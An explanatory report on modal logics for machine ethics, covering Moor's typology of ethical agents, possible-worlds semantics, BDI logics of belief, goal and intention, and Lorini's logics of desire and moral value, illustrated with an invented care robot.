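# Modal logics of desire, ideality and moral value for machine ethics, and their relation to belief-desire-intention logics

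## Possible worlds, moral attitudes and explicit moral reasoning

Machine ethics is research on making artificial agents behave in morally acceptable ways. Some of this research uses modal logic, the logic of expressions such as "necessarily", "knows that" and "ought to". Logicians write formulas describing what an agent knows, desires, values and prefers, and work out what those formulas imply about the agent's choices. Emiliano Lorini, a logician at the research institute IRIT in Toulouse, has developed this approach furthest. The approach grew out of belief-desire-intention (BDI) logic, which describes an agent by what it believes, wants and has decided to do.

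### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), called a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations into its workings. His examples include a cash machine, which pays out the right sum, checks that the account can cover it and often limits the day's withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm that goes off when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent acts "from" ethics, as Moor put it, and not merely according to ethics. It has general principles that it can apply to varied situations, and it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict.

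Moor placed these two kinds of agent between a weaker kind and a stronger one. An ethical-impact agent has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, which are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Moor's 2006 typology is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

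Much of the appeal of formulas comes from Moor's way of testing an explicit agent. Because people disagree about ethics, comparing a robot's decisions with human ones settles little, and Moor thought it more credible to ask the robot for its justifications. But a language model can now write a fluent justification for almost any verdict, whether or not the stated reasons had any part in producing it. A logical derivation is harder to fake because its steps are the justification. If "help the resident" follows from formulas for a robot's knowledge and values, anyone can check each step, or remove a premise and see whether the verdict still stands. *Incoherent by Design* (2026), a study of moral self-consistency in language models, similarly recommends modal logic because it separates statements of fact from statements of what ought to be, and so allows a rigorous test of whether a set of moral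 claims is consistent. People still have to decide which values to write down and what in the robot's sensor data counts as a fallen resident.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the distinction between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, made the more basic objection that Moor's test depends on how a machine reasons internally, which regulators often cannot find out. They proposed a test for an outside observer instead. The observer must have a theory of which actions count as ethical that partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any rival theory. The observer must also be unable to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. A program that picks the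 best option from a fixed table of utilities fails this test, so they class it as implicit.

The same is quite possibly true of a robot whose every verdict follows by proof from a published list of formulas, since anyone with the list could predict its verdicts. That seems an odd result for a machine that represents moral considerations and derives its verdict from them, which is what "explicit moral reasoning" means in the tradition Lorini works in. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues offer that tradition an account of verification. Engineers try to guarantee that an implicit agent never behaves in certain ways, whereas for an explicit agent they have to guarantee that certain considerations always enter into the decision. The second guarantee is much easier to establish when the considerations are written out.

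We can say that a robot "knows" or "values" something without implying that it has an inner life. Moor borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practice of treating a complex system as if it had beliefs and goals, because this predicts its behaviour well. Moor added that one can do this without thinking that a computer believes or desires as people do.

### Possible worlds and a care robot

In ordinary propositional logic, the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. This does not hold for sentences with modal expressions such as "necessarily". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the example of "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets", which are both true, although only the first is necessarily true. To determine whether something is necessary, known or obligatory, one has to look beyond the actual facts, and logicians do this with possible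 worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, meaning that it fixes the truth or falsity of every basic statement under consideration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out that these "worlds" may be situations, stages of a process, information states or just points in a graph.

The running example is a care robot invented for this report. Its battery is low, and a resident has fallen. Let *c* stand for "the robot recharges now" and *h* for "the robot helps the fallen resident now". Each statement is either true or false, so there are four possible worlds.

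| World | *c* | *h* | What happens | Open, given what the robot knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | It recharges and helps | No: it knows that it cannot do both now |
| w2 | true | false | It only recharges | Yes |
| w3 | false | true | It only helps | Yes |
| w4 | false | false | It does neither | Yes |

The worlds w2, w3 and w4 form the robot's information set, the worlds it cannot tell apart from the actual one given what it knows. Logicians represent this with an accessibility relation, R. For knowledge, "wRv" means that an agent in world w has no information that rules out v. Here R links each of w2, w3 and w4 to all three, and links w1 only to itself.

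Two operators then do the work. The "box", □, behaves like "all", and the "diamond", ◇, like "some":

- □A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world v such that wRv.
- ◇A is true at w if and only if A is true at some world v such that wRv.

Each operator can be defined using the other, since ◇A is equivalent to ¬□¬A ("it is not the case that, in all accessible worlds, A is false"). A modal operator is any symbol, like □ or ◇, that turns a statement into another statement about it. If the box means "the robot knows that", we can read what the robot knows from the table. Suppose the robot will help, so w3 is the actual world. Then □¬(*c* ∧ *h*) is true, because the robot does not do both in any world of the information set. But □*h* is false, because the set still includes w2 and w4, where the robot does not help, so it does not yet know that it will. ◇*h* is true, because as far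 as the robot knows, it may help.

### What the axioms require

The box can stand for knowledge, belief, obligation or something else, and the laws it should obey depend on the reading. Five laws come up often, and their names are mostly historical accidents. In the middle column, the box means "the agent knows that".

| Axiom | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|
| K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | An agent that knows that A implies B, and knows A, also knows B | None |
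| D: □A → ◇A | What the agent knows is compatible with its information | Serial: from every world at least one world is accessible |
| T: □A → A | What the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| 4: □A → □□A | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5: ¬□A → □¬□A | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

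If every world is accessible from itself, then whatever holds in all worlds accessible from a given world also holds in that world, which is what T states. D rules out worlds from which no world is accessible, because every statement, even a contradiction, would trivially hold in all of their accessible worlds.

Choosing a logic for an attitude largely means choosing axioms from this list. Many logicians and computer scientists use K, T and 5 for knowledge. This system is called S5, and 4 follows from its other axioms. For belief they replace T with D, because beliefs may be false but should not contradict each other, and keep 4 and 5, which gives KD45. These choices are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reports that Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge, rejected 5, and that Timothy Williamson has argued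 against 4 where knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Any robot with noisy sensors relies on such observation.

Every operator that obeys the truth clause for the box satisfies K. Together with the rule that every theorem is known, K makes the agent logically omniscient, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however remote. No person does, nor does any computer with finite time. Defenders, following Hintikka, reply that the formulas describe what is implicit in an agent's information, not what the agent has worked out.

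The logic of obligation must drop T, because what ought to be is not always the case. The robot may fail to help even when helping is obligatory. The traditional logic therefore keeps only K and D, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) set out in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*. Here "wRv" means that v is a morally acceptable alternative to w, and D requires every world to have one. Suppose the robot's designers make both *c* and *h* obligatory. The robot then does both in every acceptable world, which leaves only w1, and the robot knows w1 is impossible. If impossible worlds cannot count as acceptable, no acceptable world remains and D fails. Most deontic logicians still accept D, though some hold that such conflicts of obligation do occur. An operator with weaker laws is needed to describe, rather than rule out, an agent torn between obligations.

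Obligation divides worlds into those that are acceptable and those that are not. Choice often needs a finer ordering of worlds, and the same machinery provides it if "wRv" means "v is at least as good as w", which logicians often write w ⪯ v. This relation is normally reflexive and transitive, so T and 4 hold for the operator "in all worlds at least as good as this one". It need not be total. One designer might rank w3 above w2 and w2 above w4. Another might rank both w2 and w3 above w4 but leave the two incomparable, reasoning that a charged battery and a resident back on their feet are goods of different kinds. In the models of *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini 2021), an agent compares only worlds within its information set. This excludes w1, where the robot recharges and helps, even though it may well be the most attractive of the four.

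### Fitting the world and changing it

Knowledge and belief differ from the other attitudes in their direction of fit, a distinction that Lorini (2017), in *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, drew in the terms of the philosopher John Searle. Epistemic attitudes such as knowledge and belief are supposed to be true ("mind-to-world" fit), while motivational attitudes are supposed to be realised ("world-to-mind" fit). If the robot believes that the resident is on the floor when she is in her chair, the belief has to change. If the robot values her being helped and nobody is helping her, the situation should change, and the robot has a reason to act. This is also why T suits knowledge but would be absurd for desire, where it would mean that everything the agent wants is already so.

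Desires, moral values, preferences and intentions (the goals or actions an agent has settled on) are all motivational attitudes. On Lorini's account, desires and moral values are the basic ones, and an agent forms its preferences, the overall ranking that guides its choice, from both.

A desire, for Lorini, is an anticipation of something pleasant that moves the agent to pursue it. Someone who desires sushi enjoys imagining the meal and sets off for the restaurant. A moral value is the attitude of an agent that thinks a state of affairs ought to be promoted because it is good in itself. No pleasure need come with it. Fulfilling a value may give no satisfaction and betraying it may cause no felt discomfort, and still the agent has a motive. Lorini's example is a citizen who pays taxes not simply to escape punishment but out of a sense of obligation, having taken over a norm of the community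 as a personal value. "Good" here means good from the agent's own point of view. An agent with terrible moral values still has moral values in this sense. (Whether values are in the end a sort of desire, or a sort of belief, is a separate dispute.)

The contrast between desires and moral values is harder to apply to machines than the formulas suggest, since a care robot presumably feels no pleasure. Lorini holds that the designer of an artificial agent should specify what activates its desires, and describes a robotic assistant whose desire to give an old person a medicine becomes active at four o'clock every day. Many people would call this a value rather than a desire. In a robot, then, the distinction depends on what the designers classify as desires or values and on how each affects its choices, rather than on anything the robot feels.

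The care robot desires to recharge (*c*) and holds that helping the fallen resident (*h*) is good in itself. Lorini distinguishes two kinds of moral dilemma. The robot faces a conflict between a desire and a moral value, as did Adam and Eve, who desired the fruit but had a moral obligation not to eat it. The other kind is a conflict between moral values, like that of a Catholic soldier who feels bound both to defend the country and not to kill. The robot would face this second kind if two residents had fallen and it could reach only one.

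## Belief, goal and intention in BDI logics

BDI logics treat a decision that an agent has to keep to as an intention. For example, if the care robot settles its dilemma in favour of the resident, it has to keep to that decision while it crosses the room, even though its battery is running down and the charger is close by.

### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that an intention is more than certain beliefs and desires, contrary to most philosophical theories. Desires and intentions both motivate, but a desire is only a potential influence on what someone does, whereas an intention controls it.

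Bratman gave two reasons why agents need such an attitude. They have little time to think at the moment of action, so they have to decide some things in advance. They also have to coordinate with other agents and with their own later actions. Intentions serve neither purpose if agents keep reopening them, so intentions have what Bratman called inertia, meaning that agents tend not to reconsider them.

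Intentions also filter the options an agent later considers. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. Looking up trains makes sense until the lecturer also forms the intention to drive. What the lecturer wants or believes about trains need not have changed, so a theory with only beliefs and desires struggles with such cases. However, an option that clashes with existing intentions and beliefs remains admissible if adopting it would change the beliefs responsible for the clash.

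Most intentions are partial plans. Someone who intends to visit Paris in the spring may not choose a weekend, train or hotel until later. Bratman's agents give up an intention only when they have achieved it, believe they cannot achieve it, or abandon a larger intention it was meant to serve.

Bratman gave no formal semantics for his theory. Two pairs of computer scientists did so at roughly the same time, and Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI Logics for BDI Architectures*, regard the resulting logics as the most influential in the field.

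### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action. This is a surprising way to formalise Bratman's theory, because he had argued that intention could not be reduced to other attitudes. However, the definition gives an exact account of when an agent may drop a goal.

Each possible world in their logic is a single timeline, a sequence of events running infinitely far into the past and the future. The agent does not know which timeline it is on. It believes A, written BEL(A), if A is true in every timeline compatible with its beliefs. BEL obeys KD45, the usual logic of belief. The agent chooses some of these timelines, and it has A as a goal, written GOAL(A), if A is true in all the chosen ones.

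The three open rows of the care robot's table can each begin a timeline. If the robot chooses only w3, where it helps and does not recharge, then GOAL(*h*) and GOAL(¬*c*) are both true. It cannot choose w1, where it does both, because it does not believe that w1 is possible. Since the robot chooses only from timelines it believes possible, whatever is true in all of those is also true in all the chosen ones, so BEL(A) implies GOAL(A). A robot that believes the sun will rise tomorrow therefore has the goal that it will. "Goal" here covers everything that is true in all the timelines the agent has chosen, whether or not the agent desires it.

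Meyer and colleagues set out the definition of intention in three steps, slightly simplified:

1. An agent has the achievement goal that A if it has the goal that A will eventually be true and believes that A is now false: GOAL(eventually A) ∧ BEL(¬A).
2. This goal is persistent if the agent will keep it until it believes either that A is true or that A will never be true.
3. The agent intends A if it has the persistent goal that A and believes that it will at some point bring A about by an action of its own.

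In the full version, an agent may also drop a persistent goal when some further condition comes true. For example, a student who has forgotten the dormitory key plans to climb over the wall, but gives up the plan when someone opens the door, even though climbing is still possible. A moral objection could be such a condition, but Cohen and Levesque left the condition unspecified, so a designer who wanted the care robot to drop a plan on moral grounds would have to specify them.

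Critics have found the definition both too strict and too loose. Under the third step, a robot that calls a nurse to lift the resident does not intend that she be lifted, because the nurse's action, not the robot's, has that result. Sadek and Bretier relaxed the definition to cover such cases. They also discussed a stronger one, which commits the agent to doing everything it can to achieve its goal. Herzig and Longin objected that such an agent would want to use every possible means, including illegal ones. For example, someone who intends to reach Paris during a train strike might have to steal a car. They also pointed out that an agent needs a way to find out that it has succeeded. Under the original definition, a general who will never learn whether a message arrived can never drop the goal of getting it delivered. They proposed that the agent's goal should be to come to believe that A.

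Munindar Singh raised further problems, which Creel (2005) tried to repair in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. For example, the theory requires an agent to believe that what it intends is currently false, so it cannot intend to repeat an action immediately after performing it successfully. This would be a problem for a robot that needs to press a call button twice. Creel still judged the theory a success as a specification for designing agents, which was its inventors' intended use, and cited applications in industrial robotics and teamwork software.

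### Choices as branches in time

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stayed closer to Bratman by giving intention its own operator. They also made each possible world a time tree, with one past and many possible futures. The branches leaving a point represent the actions open to the agent there, and an agent that is unsure of the facts considers several trees possible. An ordinary decision tree would represent the choice of action with a decision node and the uncertainty with a chance node.

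The care robot's three open worlds become three branches of one tree, in which it recharges, helps or does neither. If the robot also does not know whether the resident has broken a bone, it has two such trees, one for each possibility. The earlier table used the same set of worlds for the robot's ignorance and its freedom of choice, whereas time trees represent ignorance as separate trees and choice as branches within a tree.

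The operator "optional" means that something is true of at least one future from the present point, and "inevitable" means that it is true of all of them. BEL, GOAL and INTEND are each box operators with their own accessibility relation, which can change from one moment to the next. BEL obeys KD45. GOAL and INTEND obey only K and D, so an agent's goals must be consistent with one another, and so must its intentions. Desires can conflict, and Rao and Georgeff understood goals as mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

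Eight further axioms connect the attitudes to each other and to action. The first two apply only to formulas that do not claim that anything is inevitable, except inside one of the three attitude operators. These can be called option formulas. In the table, *e* is a primitive action, meaning one that the agent can perform directly in a single step.

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GOAL(A) → BEL(A), for option formulas | The agent believes that its goals are achievable |
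| 2 | INTEND(A) → GOAL(A), for option formulas | What the agent intends is among its goals |
| 3 | INTEND(does(*e*)) → does(*e*) | The agent attempts any primitive action it intends |
| 4 | INTEND(A) → BEL(INTEND(A)) | The agent believes that it has the intentions it has |
| 5 | GOAL(A) → BEL(GOAL(A)) | The agent believes that it has the goals it has |
| 6 | INTEND(A) → GOAL(INTEND(A)) | The agent has the goal of having its intentions |
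| 7 | done(*e*) → BEL(done(*e*)) | The agent notices which primitive actions have occurred |
| 8 | INTEND(A) → inevitable(eventually ¬INTEND(A)) | The agent does not hold on to any intention forever |

Axiom 3 guarantees that an agent will attempt what it intends, but success depends on the environment. The logic distinguishes an action that fails from one that does not occur, so it treats a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails differently from one who never tried. Meyer and colleagues think the axiom is too demanding, because an agent might reasonably delay acting on an intention.

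### Realism and the visit to the dentist

A rational agent should not aim at what it believes to be impossible. Logicians call conditions that secure this "realism", and have proposed at least three. Cohen and Levesque required the chosen worlds to be among the believed ones. Rao and Georgeff required every believed tree to contain a goal tree, which is a sub-tree with some branches removed and nothing else changed. They also required every goal tree to contain an intention tree, so that an agent moves from belief to intention by removing options. Sadek proposed a weaker condition, which requires only that the believed and chosen worlds overlap.

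| Condition | Requirement | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal world is a belief world | BEL(A) → GOAL(A) |
| Strong realism | Every belief world has a goal world as a sub-world | GOAL(A) → BEL(A), for option formulas |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both a goal world and a belief world | Never both BEL(A) and GOAL(¬A) |

These names follow Rao and Georgeff. Meyer and colleagues call the first condition "strong realism", which can confuse readers of both texts.

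Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, attribute to Rao and Georgeff the view that a rational agent's goals may go beyond its beliefs but may not contradict them. A realistic agent may thus aim at something without believing that it will happen, but not while believing that it will not. Rao and Georgeff's companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), gave a semantics for this asymmetry in both linear and branching time.

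The choice of condition determines whether an agent must intend the side effects of its actions. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that a filling always hurts. The patient does not intend to be in pain, and a logic of intention should not entail that they do. The distinction also matters morally, because the doctrine of double effect treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm.

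Let *f* stand for "the tooth is being filled" and *p* for "the patient is in pain". In every world compatible with the patient's beliefs, *f* → *p* is always true. Under the first condition, the chosen timelines are among these worlds, so *f* → *p* is always true in them too. Because the patient has the goal of getting the tooth filled, each chosen timeline contains a filling and therefore pain, so GOAL(eventually *p*) is true. If the patient also believes they are not yet in pain, then being in pain is even one of their achievement goals.

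In Cohen and Levesque's logic, only the requirement of persistence can stop the patient's goal of being in pain from becoming an intention. If the patient later hears of a good anaesthetic and no longer expects the filling to hurt, the patient will drop the goal without having been in pain and without thinking pain impossible. The goal was therefore never persistent, and the patient never intended the pain. Rao and Georgeff objected that this solution depends on the patient's change of mind. If the patient goes on believing that fillings hurt, the requirement does not stop the goal from becoming an intention.

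Their own logic blocks the inference earlier. Suppose the patient has one belief tree, *b*, and two goal trees, *g1* and *g2*. *g1* is a sub-tree of *b* and contains a filling with pain, while *g2* contains a filling without pain and is not a sub-tree of *b*. Strong realism holds because *b* has *g1* as a sub-tree, and the condition does not restrict *g2*. Having the tooth filled is a goal because it happens in both goal trees, but being in pain is not, because it does not happen in *g2*. Repeating the construction with intention trees inside the goal trees keeps the pain out of the patient's intentions. If every goal tree also had to be a sub-tree of some belief tree, *g2* would be ruled out and the pain would be a goal again. Weak realism blocks the inference because it too allows goal worlds that the agent does not believe possible.

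A drawback of this solution is that goals now depend partly on worlds that the agent has ruled out. The patient can avoid wanting pain because the patient's goals allow for a painless filling, which the patient is certain will not happen. One can defend this, since a patient who is certain of pain may well still picture the visit without it, and can use the belief about pain to decide to bring a painkiller. The solution also covers only side effects that the agent infers from its beliefs. GOAL and INTEND obey K, and the agent intends every logical truth, so if *p* followed from *f* by logic alone, the patient would have to intend *p*. To avoid side effects altogether, Su and colleagues replaced accessibility relations with a more permissive semantics. In their logic, an agent can have the goal that A and B are both true without having A as a goal, which is also odd.

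### When an agent may give up

Rao and Georgeff treated persistence as a strategy that designers can choose, separately from what an intention is. They described three strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded:

INTEND(inevitable eventually A) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable eventually A) until BEL(A))

A single-minded agent also drops its intention when it no longer believes that A is an option, so its formula ends in "until (BEL(A) ∨ ¬BEL(optional eventually A))". An open-minded agent drops its intention when A is no longer among its goals, so the last part of its formula is ¬GOAL(optional eventually A) instead. If the care robot's lifting arm breaks and nobody else is around to help, a single-minded robot will stop trying to get the resident into her chair, and a blindly committed one will carry on. If she asks it to leave her on the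 floor until the nurse has seen her, only an open-minded robot can drop the intention in response, and only if her request removes the goal. Designers can mix the strategies, for instance by making an agent open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means.

None of the three formulas includes a moral reason for stopping. If a single-minded robot learns that lifting the resident would injure her, it keeps its intention as long as lifting her remains possible. An open-minded robot may stop, but the logic doesn't specify what would make it drop the goal.

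The simplest provable consequence of these strategies is that a blindly committed agent that obeys axiom 8 will inevitably come to believe it has achieved what it intends, however difficult that is. Under blind commitment, the agent either keeps the intention forever or comes to believe it has succeeded, and axiom 8 rules out the first. If the agent's beliefs are always true, it does succeed. Few agents could therefore satisfy both blind commitment and axiom 8. Rao and Georgeff were dissatisfied with the result because the proof does not use axiom 3, so the conclusion holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then proved the more useful theorem that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome along the way.

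Branching time also resolves the Little Nell problem, which Drew McDermott described in 1982. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger. Confident of success, the rescuer concludes that she will be safe and therefore drops the intention to save her. This reasoning is hard to avoid if there is only one future. With branching time, the rescuer believes only that the girl is safe on some branch, and the other branches are reason enough to keep the intention.

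### KARO

A third approach, KARO (for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), builds on dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about what programs do. It has operators for knowledge, belief, desire, what is true after an action, and what the agent is able to do, and it defines the other attitudes in terms of these. A goal is something that the agent desires, that is not yet true, and that the agent could bring about by some sequence of actions within its abilities and opportunities. An agent "possibly intends" an action with a certain result if it knows that it can achieve the result by that action and that the result is one of its goals. The care robot can therefore desire to recharge and help at the same time, but cannot have this as a goal, because no sequence of actions available to it would achieve it.

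In KARO, an agent is committed to the actions on its agenda. The special action "commit" adds an action to the agenda, and "uncommit" removes it. The agent cannot uncommit as long as it still intends the action for some purpose. Meyer and colleagues consider this definition easier to compute than the other definitions of persistence, which refer to a possibly infinite future. Rao and Georgeff (1995) listed difficulty of computation, together with the lack of complete axiom systems, among the main criticisms of BDI logics.

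### The care robot's goals

Three formulas describe the care robot's situation in Rao and Georgeff's logic. In them, *h* is true of a branch if the robot's next action on that branch is to help, and *c* is true if its next action is to recharge.

- BEL(optional *h* ∧ optional *c* ∧ ¬optional(*c* ∧ *h*)): the robot believes that it can do either but not both.
- GOAL(optional *h* ∧ optional *c*): its goals leave room for both courses of action.
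- INTEND(inevitable *h*): it has settled on helping.

A simple model makes all three true. The belief tree has branches for helping, recharging and doing neither, the goal tree has only the first two, and the intention tree has only the branch for helping. By axiom 3, the robot then starts to help.

The second formula is weaker than one might expect because GOAL(inevitable *h*) and GOAL(inevitable *c*) cannot both be true. D rules out incompatible goals, just as it rules out conflicting obligations in traditional deontic logic. The designers have to weaken a goal, as above, or resolve the conflict before they write down the goals. The formulas also don't show how the robot got from its goals to its intention, and Rao and Georgeff set aside the question of how agents form intentions by deliberating.

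The formulas also omit the conflict that made this a moral dilemma, in which the robot desires one of the two actions and values the other. Imagine a second robot whose designers reversed these attitudes. A resident's call activates its desire to help, and it values recharging because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone in the home. All three formulas are true of this robot too, in the same model. Suppose the care home instructs both robots to follow their moral values whenever these conflict with their desires. The first robot should then help, and the second should recharge. This difference can't be derived from the formulas, because GOAL records which futures a robot has selected but not whether it desires or values them.

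Rao and Georgeff later replaced GOAL with an operator called DES, for desire, but the logic still has one operator for everything that motivates the agent, whether appetite or conscience. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, mention soldiers who blindly obey their commander, acting merely because they are obliged to, whatever they believe or desire. If such a soldier intends to have some option open, axiom 2 makes that option one of the soldier's goals, indistinguishable from a goal the soldier cares about. A designer could add a predicate to the language and write BEL(good(help)), but none of the eight axioms would connect that belief with what the robot aims at or does.

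## What it means for an agent to desire something

Rao and Georgeff's DES operator is a box, so an agent desires A if A is true in all of its desirable worlds. This causes problems when an agent likes more than one thing. Suppose a resident of the care home enjoys both tea and coffee. If she desires tea in the box sense, she drinks tea in every desirable world. If she desires coffee too, she drinks both in every desirable world, and a morning with only a cup of tea no longer counts as desirable. Each new desire leaves fewer desirable worlds, so the more things she likes, the harder she is to satisfy. A box also implies desires that people don't have. Whenever she drinks tea, it is true that she drinks tea or bleach, so if she desires to drink tea, she must also desire to drink tea or bleach.

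Believing A and believing B amounts to believing A ∧ B, so beliefs combine by conjunction. In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade hold that desires combine by disjunction, so that desiring "tea or coffee" means finding tea satisfactory and finding coffee satisfactory. According to *The Strength of Desires* (2017), a journal article on the same theory, new beliefs tend to shrink the set of worlds an agent considers possible, whereas new desires tend to enlarge the set it would find satisfactory.

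With a box, the agent desires A if every desirable world is an A-world. The operator that replaces it, which logicians call a "window", reverses this condition, so the agent desires A if every A-world is desirable. The agent then does not desire that the resident drink tea or bleach, because the worlds in which she drinks bleach are not desirable.

"Desire" here means having a taste for something or finding it enjoyable, rather than having it as a goal. For example, a guest who would enjoy either tea or coffee has not committed to drinking both when both are available.

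### Degrees of desire

Dubois and colleagues give each world *w* a degree of desirability δ(*w*) between 0 and 1. At least one world must have degree 0, because an agent that desired everything would not really desire anything. The strength of the desire for A is the degree of the least desirable A-world:

Δ(A) = the minimum of δ(*w*) over all worlds *w* where A is true

This function is called a guaranteed possibility measure because Δ(A) is the satisfaction that A guarantees, however A comes about. Suppose the resident's degrees are as follows.

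| What she drinks | δ |
|---|---|
| Tea only | 0.5 |
| Coffee only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 |

Then Δ(tea) = min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5 and Δ(coffee) = min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8. "Tea or coffee" is true in the first three worlds, so its strength is 0.5, the lower of the two. In general:

- Δ(A ∨ B) = min(Δ(A), Δ(B))
- Δ(A ∧ B) ≥ max(Δ(A), Δ(B))

The second rule holds because requiring both A and B can only remove worlds, and removing worlds cannot lower the minimum. Here Δ(tea ∧ coffee) is 0.9. The resident's desires are also consistent. She desires tea to some degree, so the world with degree 0 must be one without tea, and Δ(¬tea) = 0.

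Dubois and colleagues proved that, with finitely many worlds, any numerical scale that fits their axioms for "at least as desirable as" must be a guaranteed possibility measure. Under one axiom, if tea is at least as desirable as coffee, then "tea or orange juice" is at least as desirable as "coffee or orange juice". The theorem is not independent evidence that desires combine by disjunction, because it relies on another axiom that puts contradictions at the top of the scale. Moving them to the bottom would give the ordinary measure of possibility, in which a disjunction takes the higher of its two disjuncts' degrees.

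The degrees are meant to measure pleasantness, in keeping with Lorini's hedonic account of desire as pleasant anticipation. In his 2017 survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Lorini also accepts John Locke's observation that desire involves "uneasiness" at the lack of something good, as when a thirsty person longs for a drink. Δ does not represent this uneasiness, so a resident who already has a cup of tea in her hand still desires tea to degree 0.5.

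### Better than the worst

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, replaced the numbers with an ordering. In this system, the Dynamic Logic of Cognitive Attitudes, each agent ranks all the worlds in its information set twice, once by plausibility and once by desirability. The two rankings are independent, because Lorini wanted to model ideal agents, which do not believe things just because they would like them to be true. An agent believes A if A is true in all the most plausible worlds. The definition of desire uses the bottom of the other ranking:

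*An agent desires A if and only if no A-world is among the least desirable worlds of its information set.*

If those least desirable worlds have degree 0, this is the same as Δ(A) > 0, with Δ calculated over the information set.

The care robot's information set contains w2 (it only recharges), w3 (it only helps) and w4 (it does neither). If the robot desires only to recharge, w2 is the most desirable world and the other two are equally the least desirable. If its designers also gave it a desire to help, only w4 would be least desirable, and the robot would desire both *c* and *h* while knowing that it cannot do both. The KD operator for goals rules out this combination. It is possible here only because the robot might do neither. If the robot knew that it would do exactly one of the two, at least one of w2 and w3 would be least desirable, and it could not desire both.

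The definition captures part of Locke's point, because an agent cannot desire what it knows to be true. If A is true throughout the information set, it is true in the least desirable worlds too. (If the worlds get worse without end, there are no least desirable ones and the agent desires everything. Lorini planned a version of the logic that excludes this.) But an agent automatically desires whatever it knows to be false, because no world in the set, including the least desirable, is then an A-world. A robot that knows the resident is alive therefore desires that she be dead. This is harmless if nobody acts on impossible desires, but a designer who thinks the formulas describe the robot's motives will be misled.

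Lorini's main example shows another oddity. Two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Each wants above all to avoid a collision, and after that to avoid losing time. In the logic, each vehicle therefore desires the situation in which it stops and the other continues, because a collision would be worse and anything better than the worst situation counts as desirable. An agent that becomes aware of a new disaster will thus acquire desires for many things it was indifferent to before. The numerical theory avoids this if designers use 0 as *Nonmonotonic Desires* (Dubois, Lorini and Prade, 2014) specifies, to stand for indifference and not for repulsion. A merely tolerable world can then stay at 0 however bad the other possible worlds are.

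### Recharging while the resident lies on the floor

Both versions of the theory imply that an agent that desires A also desires A ∧ B, for any B. Every world where A and B are both true is an A-world, so if no A-world is among the least desirable, no (A ∧ B)-world is either.

In the care robot example, suppose that a nurse may come to lift the resident, so that she may be back in her chair even if the robot recharges. If the robot desires to recharge, then it also desires to recharge while the resident lies on the floor. This does not imply that it desires her to be on the floor, because she is also there in some worlds where it does not recharge, and those may be among the least desirable. The robot may also rank recharging with the resident in her chair much higher than recharging while she lies on the floor. But if a world where it recharges while she lies there is among the least desirable,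 the robot does not desire to recharge at all.

Dubois and colleagues regard the inference as generally reasonable. If Paul likes cheese and wine, he should like having both at least as much as having one. But they mention a corked bottle as an exception, and in the 2014 paper they concede that requiring every A-world to be desirable "may appear quite strong".

One defence is that these desires are tentative. They represent what attracts the agent before it adopts any goal, and a charging battery is attractive in some way even when the resident is on the floor. This defence is fair as long as some later step weighs the attraction against the robot's moral values, but it fails if a programmer connects the desire operator directly to the robot's actions.

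Lorini also compares desire with the "open" reading of permission, on which "A is permitted" means that every instance of A is acceptable. The comparison is accurate, but it gives little support to the inference, because the open reading has the same problem. On that reading, if visitors are permitted to use the kitchen, they are also permitted to use it and leave the gas on.

Lorini blocks the inference with a second operator. An agent *strongly* desires A if, within its information set, every world where A is true is more desirable than every world where A is false. The 2017 survey gives an example of this pattern for preferences. Mary wants a Nikon camera and wants to spend no more than 300 euros, but every Nikon in the shop costs more. She ranks every world where she keeps to her budget above every world where she does not, so she goes home without a camera.

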